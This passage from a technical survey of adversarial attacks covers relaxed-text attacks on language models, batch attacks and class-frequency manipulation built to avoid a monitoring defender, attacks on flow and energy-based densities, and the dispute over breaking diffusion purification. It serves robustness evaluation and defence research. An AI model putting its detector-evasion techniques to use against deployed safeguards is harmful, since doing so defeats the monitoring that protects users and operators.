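| Film reviews (IMDB) | 98.2% | 30.5% | 6.3% | 0.3% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 99.9% | 35.1% | 4.5% | 8.5% |
| MNLI, first sentence changed | 94.7% | 31.6% | 5.9% | 2.4% |
| MNLI, second sentence changed | 94.7% | 8.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Rounding all at once took about 100 queries to the model per text, while MANGO averaged between 258 and 1,647, so extra optimisation may explain part of MANGO's advantage. The sampling attack took about 1,100 queries, more than MANGO on three of the five tasks.

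The attacker can also limit the damage by keeping the entropy low during the search, so that each distribution is already close to a single token. Geisler and colleagues measured entropy by the Gini index, 1 − Σpᵢ², which is zero for a one-hot vector. Vectors with the same Gini index lie on a sphere around the point where all the non-zero probabilities are equal. To lower the index, the attacker moves the vector away from that centre to a larger sphere, then projects it back onto the simplex if necessary. For example, lowering the index from 0.42 to 0.32 changes (0.7, 0.3, 0) to (0.8, 0.2, 0). In their experiments, the average loss fell from 0.085 to 0.078 with this step. Both figures have a standard error of about 0.01, so the improvement may be due to chance.

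*Multiple Token Divergence* (2025), a paper about steering text generation, solves a similar problem with the KL divergence. Among all distributions with a chosen entropy, the closest one is a temperature-scaled version of the original. Computing it involves raising each probability to the power 1/T, dividing by the total, and finding the right T by binary search. A temperature of 0.5 changes (0.7, 0.3) to (0.84, 0.16). Neither method can resolve an exact tie, because (0.5, 0.5) is already at the centre of the sphere and temperature scaling leaves it unchanged.

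*Controlled Text Generation as Continuous Optimization with Multiple Constraints* (2021) avoids the mismatch differently. It feeds the model the most probable token at each position, so the loss is always measured on real text, but it computes the gradient as if the model had received the distribution, much as BPDA does.

A low loss on relaxed text does not show that a model is vulnerable to an attacker who can only submit real text. Geisler and his co-authors found that effective real text was much harder to find than a solution to the relaxed problem. After every step, they rounded the distributions to real text, measured its loss and kept the best text so far.

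### Attacking a whole dataset together

PGD attacks each input separately. Zheng, Chen and Ren (2018), in *Distributionally Adversarial Attack*, proposed attacking many inputs together, by treating the perturbed images as samples from a distribution μ and maximising

(average loss under μ) + c · D(μ‖p),

where p is the distribution of the clean data and c is a weight. Since p is unknown, they assumed that an image's probability is proportional to exp(−loss), which makes images that the model classifies well more likely.

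The attack works on a batch of M images, usually 100 to 200. For image i, it replaces the loss gradient gᵢ in PGD with

gᵢ + (c/M) Σⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) [gⱼ + 2(xᵢ − xⱼ)/h],

where K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/h) measures how similar two images are and h sets the scale. It then takes the sign and projects as usual, so every image keeps its own ℓ∞ budget. The first term in the brackets lets an image borrow the gradients of similar images. The second pushes images apart. With c = 0 or a single image per batch, the attack is ordinary PGD.

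The update does not quite match the objective. The divergence D(μ‖p) grows as μ becomes more concentrated, so maximising it should pull the images together, but the update pushes them apart. The experiments therefore test the update, not the objective that motivated it.

The influence of other images is also small. Zheng and his co-authors set h so that two images at the median distance have a similarity of 1/M. With M = 200 and c = 1.1, the settings for their best MNIST result, the gradients of 199 such images have a total weight of about 0.5%, compared with 100% for the image's own gradient. This small influence can still matter because of the sign function, which moves a pixel whose own gradient is almost zero a full step in the direction set by the other terms.

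The table gives robust accuracy under PGD and under the better of the paper's two versions of the attack, on networks trained against PGD.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Steps and starts | PGD | Distributionally Adversarial Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 200 steps, 50 starts | 89.49% | 88.79% |
| FashionMNIST, 0.2 | 100 steps, 10 starts | 68.54% | 65.70% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 100 steps, 1 start | 45.09% | 44.98% |
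| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 100 steps, 1 start | 14.59% | 14.43% |

On CIFAR-10 at the smaller budget, the gain is 11 of 10,000 images. Zheng and colleagues suggest it is this small because the test images are too sparse a sample of such complex data. Restarts also reduce the gain over PGD, which on FashionMNIST fell from 3.9 points with one run to 2.8 points with ten starts. On ImageNet, Zheng and colleagues compared the attack only with a one-step method, so that result does not measure a gain over PGD.

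Attacking the images together cannot make the worst case for any one image worse, since each image has the same allowed region as before. PGD could therefore have found every additional error but did not. The FashionMNIST result is mild evidence against the conjecture that no first-order attack does significantly better than PGD. A practical drawback is that the result for one image depends on which other images are in its batch.

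### Choosing how often the model predicts each class

An attack that causes many misclassifications usually changes how often the classifier predicts each class, and a defender who monitors the frequencies could notice. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020), in *Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions*, showed how an attacker can control these frequencies. The distribution here describes the labels predicted for many inputs, not the probabilities the model returns for one input.

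The attacker first computes a transition matrix T, in which tᵢⱼ is the probability of sending an input of class i to class j. If p contains the original class frequencies and p̃ the desired ones, T must satisfy pT = p̃. The attacker prefers a T with small diagonal entries, because tᵢᵢ is the probability of leaving an input in its own class. Finding T is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly.

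The target distribution can limit how many misclassifications the attacker can cause. Suppose two classes are equally common and the attacker wants the first to make up 80% of the predictions. Even if every input of the second class moves to the first, 60% of the first class must stay where it is, so at most 70% of all inputs can be misclassified. If the attacker instead wants to keep the original 50/50 split, every input can be misclassified by swapping the two classes.

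For each new input, the attacker runs a targeted attack, such as PGD, towards every other class and notes which classes it can reach within the budget. The attacker then picks one of these at random, using the probabilities in T rescaled to sum to 1. The rescaling moves the frequencies away from the target, so the researchers compared four linear programs that use different information:

- The baseline uses only the original class frequencies.
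- The bounded version also discourages transition probabilities above the share of sample inputs that could make each transition.
- The reweighted version starts from the observed reachable transitions and multiplies each by a factor.
- The subset version models which combinations of classes each input can reach. With k classes it needs up to about 2ᵏk² variables, or roughly 590,000 for 12 classes.

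They tested these on a spoken-command classifier with 12 equally common classes. The main experiments used 100 random target distributions and a targeted version of DeepFool, an attack that moves an input towards a decision boundary. The table shows the percentage of inputs the model misclassified at three ℓ2 budgets.

| Linear program | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.4% | 87.3% | 94.7% |
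| Bounded | 61.3% | 87.2% | 94.7% |
| Reweighted | 53.6% | 79.7% | 87.8% |
| Subset | 62.2% | 87.3% | 94.7% |
| Highest possible with this attack | 62.8% | 87.5% | 94.9% |

The reweighted version came closest to the target frequencies, but its misclassification rate was 7 to 9 percentage points lower. At budgets of 0.05 and above, all versions except the baseline kept the average error per class below about 0.03 and the largest error below 0.09. An average class has a frequency of 0.083, so individual classes could still be well off target. With PGD as the underlying attack, inputs could reach other classes more evenly, and the four programs performed more similarly.

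Vadillo and colleagues assumed that the model classifies every clean input correctly, and they left strongly unequal class frequencies for future work. Matching the original frequencies also hides only the overall pattern, so a detector that examines inputs one at a time is as likely to catch each perturbed recording as with the underlying attack alone.

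## Limits of gradient attacks on likelihood and diffusion models

A density model gives each data point x a log-density, log p(x), which PGD can attack directly. The attacker minimises log p(x + δ) within the budget to make an ordinary image look improbable, or maximises it to make an anomaly look ordinary. The gradient at the clean input is usually not zero, unlike that of a divergence, so the attack needs no random start.

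Normalizing flows are the easiest density models to attack because they have an exact formula. A flow sends x through an invertible network f to a latent point f(x), and

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det J|,

where p_z is usually a standard Gaussian density and J is the matrix of derivatives of f at x. The determinant measures how much f stretches the space around x. The network computes both terms, so backpropagation gives the exact gradient without any sampling.

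### Attacks on flows

*Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models* (Pope, Balaji and Feizi, 2019) begins with linear flows, which can only represent Gaussians. At the mean, the worst perturbation of ℓ2 length ε points in the direction in which the data vary least and lowers the log-density by ε²/(2λ), where λ is the variance in that direction. Suppose two neighbouring pixels are nearly always equal, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in the direction that brightens both equally and 0.01 in the direction that makes them differ. A perturbation of length 0.03 lowers the log-density by 0.005 in the first direction and by 4.5 in the second. Photographs contain many such pairs, so faint noise can make them extremely improbable under the model.

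They then ran PGD on two deep flows, GLOW and RealNVP, and reported the results in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in x. A higher number means a less probable image. The table shows averages for GLOW on CIFAR-10, with ℓ∞ budgets on the 0–255 scale.

| Trained on | No attack | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 3.4 | 6.3 | 14 | 320 | 2,000,000 |
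| Attacked images | 4.7 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Both | 3.6 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.9 |

Some very extreme images probably raised the average to 2,000,000. One picture of a frog went from 1.6 to only 150 bits per dimension at the same budget.

The attack can also raise the likelihood of random noise. With a budget of 8, an image of noise reached 4.2 bits per dimension, not far from the 3.4 of an average photograph.

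Random perturbations did much less damage than PGD. For RealNVP on CelebA faces, uniform noise with a budget of 8 raised the average from 2.9 to 5.8 bits per dimension, while PGD raised it to 14.3 after ten iterations and 24.9 after 50. The value was still rising, so even the 50-iteration result understates the worst case. The attacks used in training GLOW ran for only ten iterations, so longer attacks are needed to confirm that the networks trained on attacked images are stable.

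In the Gaussian case, this kind of training makes the model fit clean data less well. For a ten-dimensional Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and an ℓ2 budget of 1, the paper's formulas give an average drop in log-density of 3.6 under attack. Refitting the Gaussian to attacked data raises its variance by 72%, which reduces the drop to 2.1 but also lowers the average log-density of clean data by 0.6. As with the Fisher penalty on posterior estimators, the model becomes more stable partly by spreading out.

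Pope and his co-authors conclude that every further round multiplies the variance by the same factor, so enough rounds can make the drop as small as desired. This holds only if each round attacks the previous round's data with a budget that grows along with the data. If each round attacks the clean data again, as adversarial training normally does, the same perturbation directly away from the mean is still best, and the variance stops growing after the first round.

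### Why a change in density need not be a failure

The low density assigned to the attacked frog may be correct, even though the image still looks like a frog. Real photographs may almost never contain the pattern that PGD added, and if so, an accurate density model should also give the image a low score. In the two-pixel example, the Gaussian was correct and its log-density still fell by 4.5. Nobody can tell how much of a drop is an error without knowing the true density.

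The attack also does not change the model's weights, so the model still generates the same images. The attack does harm only when someone uses the model's likelihood score, for example to flag unusual medical scans. The natural measure of success is then the share of scans for which the detector's decision changes, at a threshold fixed in advance. Pope and colleagues report only average densities, and that share can't be calculated from them.

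Density can be a poor guide to whether an image resembles the training data, even without an attack. Pope and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which GLOW gave lower likelihoods to images like those it was trained on than to images from other datasets. Densities also depend on how the data are stored. Recording each pixel as its square root changes the ratio between the densities of two images, but not the KL divergence between two distributions.

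### Whether adversarial images look improbable

Researchers have used density to explain why classifiers fail, but they have reached opposite conclusions about whether adversarial images are improbable.

In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) argued that adversarial images mostly lie in regions of low probability. They trained a PixelCNN on clean CIFAR-10 images. This model predicts an image one pixel value at a time, so it gives an exact likelihood. They then attacked a separate classifier with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. The PixelCNN typically gave the attacked images likelihoods several orders of magnitude lower than clean ones.

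The resulting detector ranks each new image's likelihood among those of the training images. If 499 of 50,000 training images are no more likely than the new one, its p-value is 500/50,001, or about 0.01.

Random noise of the same size also lowered the likelihood, but the classifier still labeled 87% of the noisy images correctly, compared with none of the images attacked with the basic iterative method. A low likelihood therefore shows that an image has been perturbed, but it does not explain the wrong label.

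Beadini and Masi (2023), in *Exploring the Connection between Robust and Generative Models*, found the opposite, using a density taken from the attacked classifier itself. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) had introduced this reading of a classifier. If zᵢ is the score of class i, the energy of an input is

E(x) = −log Σ exp(zᵢ),

and the classifier's implied density is proportional to exp(−E(x)), so low energy means high density. After 40 steps of untargeted PGD with a budget of 8/255, the attacked images had much lower energy than real ones, and the energy fell further with each additional step.

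The attack's own loss helps to explain this. The cross-entropy for the true class y is

−z_y + log Σ exp(zᵢ) = −z_y − E(x),

so an attacker who maximises it gains by lowering the energy. Suppose the scores are (8, 0), with the first class correct. An attack that changes them to (2, 20) lowers the energy from −8 to −20. One that changes them to (−8, 0) also flips the label, but raises the energy to almost zero. Untargeted PGD keeps increasing the winning wrong score after the label has flipped, which pushes the energy down.

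A targeted attack minimises the cross-entropy for its chosen class, so the energy term has the opposite sign to that in an untargeted attack. This matches the result reported in *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models* (Mirza, 2024) that targeted attacks raise an input's energy and untargeted attacks lower it.

An ordinary classifier's energy is also a questionable measure of probability density. Adding the same number to all of an image's class scores changes its energy but not its class probabilities or the training loss. Standard training therefore does not directly constrain the energy to match how common an image is.

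The two findings are compatible because they concern different models. The PixelCNN was trained to model photographs and played no part in the attack, while the energy was computed from the network that PGD attacked. Papers still disagree about the energy of adversarial images. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) starts from the view that it is usually high, but finds it nearly indistinguishable from that of clean images under robust classifiers.

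Neither kind of density gives a reliable defence. Beadini and Masi's energy threshold detected 98.4% of PGD images on CIFAR-10 while wrongly flagging 1.6% of clean ones. When they added λE(x + δ) to the attack's loss, with λ = 1.2, the energies of attacked and real images largely overlapped, and the classifier's accuracy still fell to 0%.

With λ = 1, the two energy terms would cancel and leave only −z_y, so the attacker would just lower the true class's score. *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021) used that objective and reduced an ordinary classifier's accuracy to about 0.1%. Low energy is therefore a side effect of one loss, and an attacker can avoid it by choosing another.

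PixelCNN poses a different problem, because following even its exact gradient may not raise the likelihood. Song and colleagues tried to raise the likelihood of attacked images with a standard gradient-based optimiser, but most runs lowered it. Choosing the most probable allowed value for each pixel in turn worked much better, and this method became the PixelDefend defence. An attacker who can use the same pixel-by-pixel method also avoids the problem with gradient search.

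Song and colleagues attacked PixelDefend and its classifier together, but the gradients vanished and the images did not change. Athalye and colleagues later broke the defence with BPDA, and found that adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier made it no more robust.

### Four obstacles in diffusion models

A diffusion model trains on images with added noise. After t noise steps, an image x has become

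xₜ = √aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · η,

where η is Gaussian noise and aₜ falls from 1 towards 0 as t grows. The network receives xₜ and t and predicts η. The sampler that produces an image runs this network at every step and often adds a little fresh noise as well.

Most attacks on these models that are evaluated by robust accuracy target diffusion purification. In this defense, the defender adds noise to an incoming image, uses the diffusion model to remove it, and gives the result to an ordinary classifier, hoping that the attacker's perturbation disappears along with the noise. The attacker can run PGD on the classifier's loss, but the gradient must pass back through the diffusion model's whole sampling chain. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes the failure of earlier attacks to high memory use, randomness, and vanishing or exploding gradients.

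Backpropagation normally stores the intermediate results of every step in memory. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that five denoising steps of a 2 GB model can require 25 GB. At that rate, 100 steps would require about 500 GB.

Checkpointing avoids most of this memory use by storing only the image between steps and recomputing the rest during backpropagation. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) describes an attack that computes exact gradients with memory that does not grow with the number of steps. Memory therefore limits evaluators with modest hardware or unsuitable software but does not protect the model against a better-equipped attacker, although the attack still takes computing time.

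**Randomness.** Randomness is partly a real obstacle, because the attacker cannot know which noise the defender will draw. Averaging gradients over many draws, as described earlier for other random defences, helps the attacker find a perturbation that works for most of them. Using too few draws weakens the evaluation without making the defence any stronger. The random error in the averaged gradient is about 2.5 times smaller with 128 draws than with 20.

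*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested how much protection comes from the noise by giving the attacker access to the random draws. It concluded that purification relies mostly on randomness to avoid effective attack directions and has little ability to remove the perturbation.

**Unstable or inaccurate gradients.** A gradient can vanish or explode, and it can also be inaccurate if the attacker approximates it. For example, the adjoint method saves memory by solving a second differential equation for the gradient. This gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

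*Test-time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost* (2024) found that calling the adjoint method once for the whole chain gave a weaker attack than making separate calls along it. Approximation errors like these affect the evaluator's gradient, but they are not evidence of whether adversarial images exist.

An attacker may want to change the distribution of images that a diffusion model generates from some input c, such as a photograph to be edited. The divergence between the original and changed distributions has no closed form, because the probability of a finished image is an integral over every chain of noisy images that could have led to it. A purification attack does not need this divergence, because the classifier supplies a loss.

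The KL divergence between whole chains is easier. If both chains start from the same noise distribution and each step is Gaussian with a fixed variance σₜ², it equals

Σₜ E[ ‖mₜ(xₜ, c) − mₜ(xₜ, c + δ)‖² / (2σₜ²) ],

where mₜ is the mean of the next image and E averages over clean chains. This is an upper limit on the divergence between the finished images, because looking only at the last image discards information. A small value guarantees similar outputs, but a large value does not guarantee different ones, since two chains can take different routes to the same image. The missing formula restricts the attacker's choice of loss, while an evaluator can still compare samples of the finished images.

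### The denoising loss as a substitute

Attackers often avoid the chain altogether by maximising the loss that the network minimised in training:

E‖η − η̂(√aₜ(x + δ) + √(1 − aₜ)η, t)‖²,

where η̂ is the network's prediction and the average runs over random noise η and random times t. Each PGD step draws one or more pairs of η and t, runs the network once for each, and follows the gradient. Memory no longer depends on the length of the chain.

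This loss measures how badly the network predicts noise around the perturbed image. It contains no clean output, target or class label, so a higher value does not show that a generated image has changed. It also treats each diffusion time separately, although later steps in a real denoising chain may correct an earlier error or make it worse. The usual training loss also drops the weights that would turn the prediction errors into a bound on log p(x), so it is not the log-density.

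The average over times may also match the task poorly. A purifier that adds only 100 of 1,000 noise steps never uses the network at the other 900 noise levels. If the attack draws t uniformly from all 1,000, 90% of its draws fall on those unused levels.

The 2025 customization paper used this loss to test how stable purification is. It ran PGD for 100 steps with a budget of 16/255, then purified the clean and attacked images at two noise levels and generated 100 samples for each combination. Comparing finished samples is a better test than reporting the loss. If such an attack fails, the model may be robust, or the loss may not measure the damage the attacker wants.

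### The dispute over diffusion purification

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure and tested the full defence with attacks that used adjoint gradients. The paper reported that DiffPure largely outperformed earlier methods under AutoAttack and several other attacks, but that purification was too slow for real-time use.

The theoretical argument was correct that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together, but the remaining difference can be large. For example, an attack might move every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, and a common noise schedule raises the variance added per step from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps. After 100 steps, the noise in each value has a standard deviation more than five times the size of the remaining perturbation. But the perturbation covers 3,072 values, so its total length is about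 ten times that standard deviation, and the KL divergence between the distributions of the two noisy images is still about 53 nats. At this setting, the noise alone does not remove the perturbation, so the outcome depends on how the denoising network handles it.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, questioned the gradients used in such tests. When the full chain did not fit in memory, they computed gradients through a substitute chain that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps. They still ran the full defence when measuring accuracy. They ran 200 PGD iterations on 512 CIFAR-10 images, averaging gradients over 20 random draws. The table gives robust accuracy for DiffPure and two other purifiers at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

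| Defence | BPDA | AutoAttack, direct gradients | PGD, direct gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.5% | 63.6% | 46.8% |
| ADP | 66.9% | 59.5% | 33.5% |
| GDMP | 75.6% | not given | 24.1% |

"Direct" here means backpropagation through either the full or the shortened chain. DiffPure's accuracy under PGD was 74.4% with adjoint gradients and 46.8% with the corrected ones, so replacing the gradient alone lowered it by about 28 points. The corrected figure is close to the 44.0% of the PGD-trained network that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, DiffPure's accuracy under PGD was still 79.5%, so the correction matters much less under that threat model.

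BPDA usually treats a purifier's derivative as 1, which is a poor approximation for diffusion purifiers. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows that diffusion purifiers substantially change even clean images, while blurring and JPEG compression change them much less. It also finds that purification rarely restores the clean image and more often smooths or redirects the perturbation.

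*ADBM* (2024) used full gradients with checkpointing and measured 45.8% robust accuracy for DiffPure with 100 denoising steps, nearly the same as Lee and Kim's estimate. With DDIM, a faster sampler, robust accuracy was 41.2% for 100 steps and 41.4% for a single step. At least for that sampler, the extra steps made the gradient harder to compute but did not make the defence more robust.

The next disagreement was about how to measure success against a defence that can label the same image differently on different runs. Suppose that, for one perturbed image, purification leads to the wrong label 20% of the time. A single test counts the image as robust with probability 80%. If an attacker may submit it ten times and needs only one error, it counts as robust with probability 11%. If the defender instead purifies it 11 times and takes a majority vote, the vote is right 99% of the time.

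Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued in *DiffHammer* that a single test understates the risk from repeated submissions. They also argued that averaging gradients over every draw can hinder an attack, because different draws may require conflicting changes, and proposed concentrating on the most vulnerable draws.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, agreed about repeated tests but favoured correcting the gradients over designing specialised attacks. They found faults in earlier gradient code, including DiffHammer's. In some programs, rounding probably caused the network to receive slightly different times during backpropagation than during purification. In others, the gradient ignored guidance, an extra signal that some purifiers take from the original input. They report that standard attacks work better than the specialised ones once the gradients are correct. When a single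 failure among several purifications of an image counted as a successful attack, robust accuracy was below 17.19%. Majority voting across the purifications partly restored robust accuracy.

They also offer a theorem and interpret it to mean that the attack turns the purifier into a generator of adversarial images. The proof treats the network's parameters as if they depended on the input, although the attacker never changes the weights. It does establish that the gradient of the expected error passes through the purifier as well as the classifier. That supports attacking the purifier and classifier together, but finding how far the error will rise requires experiments.

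Another attack from the same paper spreads low-frequency changes over many pixels and reduces robust accuracy to about 0%, even under majority voting. This result is not comparable with the 46.8% at 8/255 because the attack limits perceptual difference instead of an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norm.

More recent work has not ended the dispute:

- *Keep It Real* (2025) attacked a weaker purifier with nine denoising steps. A BPDA attack at 8/255 produced no useful gradients. In a separate PGD run that started with 64 correctly classified images, worst-case accuracy was 14.1% after 100 iterations, or nine images. The run took two days on two A100 processors.
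- *TARO* (2026) repeated the low-frequency attack on CIFAR-10, averaging over 20 draws. A version of DiffPure and a one-step purifier both fell to 0.0%. The paper's own defence remained substantially more robust, including against images made for DiffPure. The second result is weaker evidence, because those images were not designed to defeat the new defence.
- *NADD* (2026) tested another new purifier using PGD averaged over 20 draws. It follows Lee and Kim's approach to evaluation and notes that adjoint gradients are not exact.

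*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the treatment of randomness as still under debate. There is strong evidence that early tests overstated DiffPure's robustness, since separate groups found large drops in robustness when they used better gradients. How much robustness remains depends on the threat model and on which of the three measures an evaluator chooses.

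### Latent diffusion and the image encoder

Latent diffusion models add and remove noise in a VAE's latent code instead of in the pixels, so an attacker can use the encoder attacks described earlier. If the perturbation moves the code towards that of another image before denoising, the denoising network may be given the wrong code and still work correctly.

*Pixel is a Barrier* (2024), by Xue and Chen, argues that diffusion models are more robust than people had thought, with pixel space acting as the barrier. This fits the idea that attacks on latent models mainly exploit the encoder. Comparing a latent model with a pixel model is not enough to confirm that idea, because the models may also differ in size, training data and image resolution. A more direct test would add random changes directly to the latent code, of the same size as those the attack causes there. If they did as much damage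 as the attack, the denoising network would be sensitive too.

The successful attacks on purifiers do not contradict the claim about pixel models. An attack on a purifier succeeds when the classifier changes its label, which may take only a slight change in the purified image, whereas an attack on image generation usually has to change the picture visibly. A diffusion model could therefore resist attacks on image generation and still pass on enough of a perturbation to fool an ordinary classifier.

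### Protective perturbations

Some artists add small perturbations to pictures they publish, hoping to stop image generators from learning their style. Here the artist is the attacker, and the attack succeeds if a model trained on the pictures imitates the style badly. The imitator has the advantage of moving second, because the artist must fix the perturbation before publication, while the imitator can process the picture afterwards and choose the model.

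Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, evaluated popular protection tools with millions of downloads. Simple, widely available image processing greatly weakened the protection, and a user study indicated that people could bypass every tool tested. Hönig and colleagues conclude that the tools give artists a false sense of security. The perturbations in the 2025 customization paper are designed to survive purification, but testing them against today's purifiers cannot show that a published picture will stay protected against later ones.
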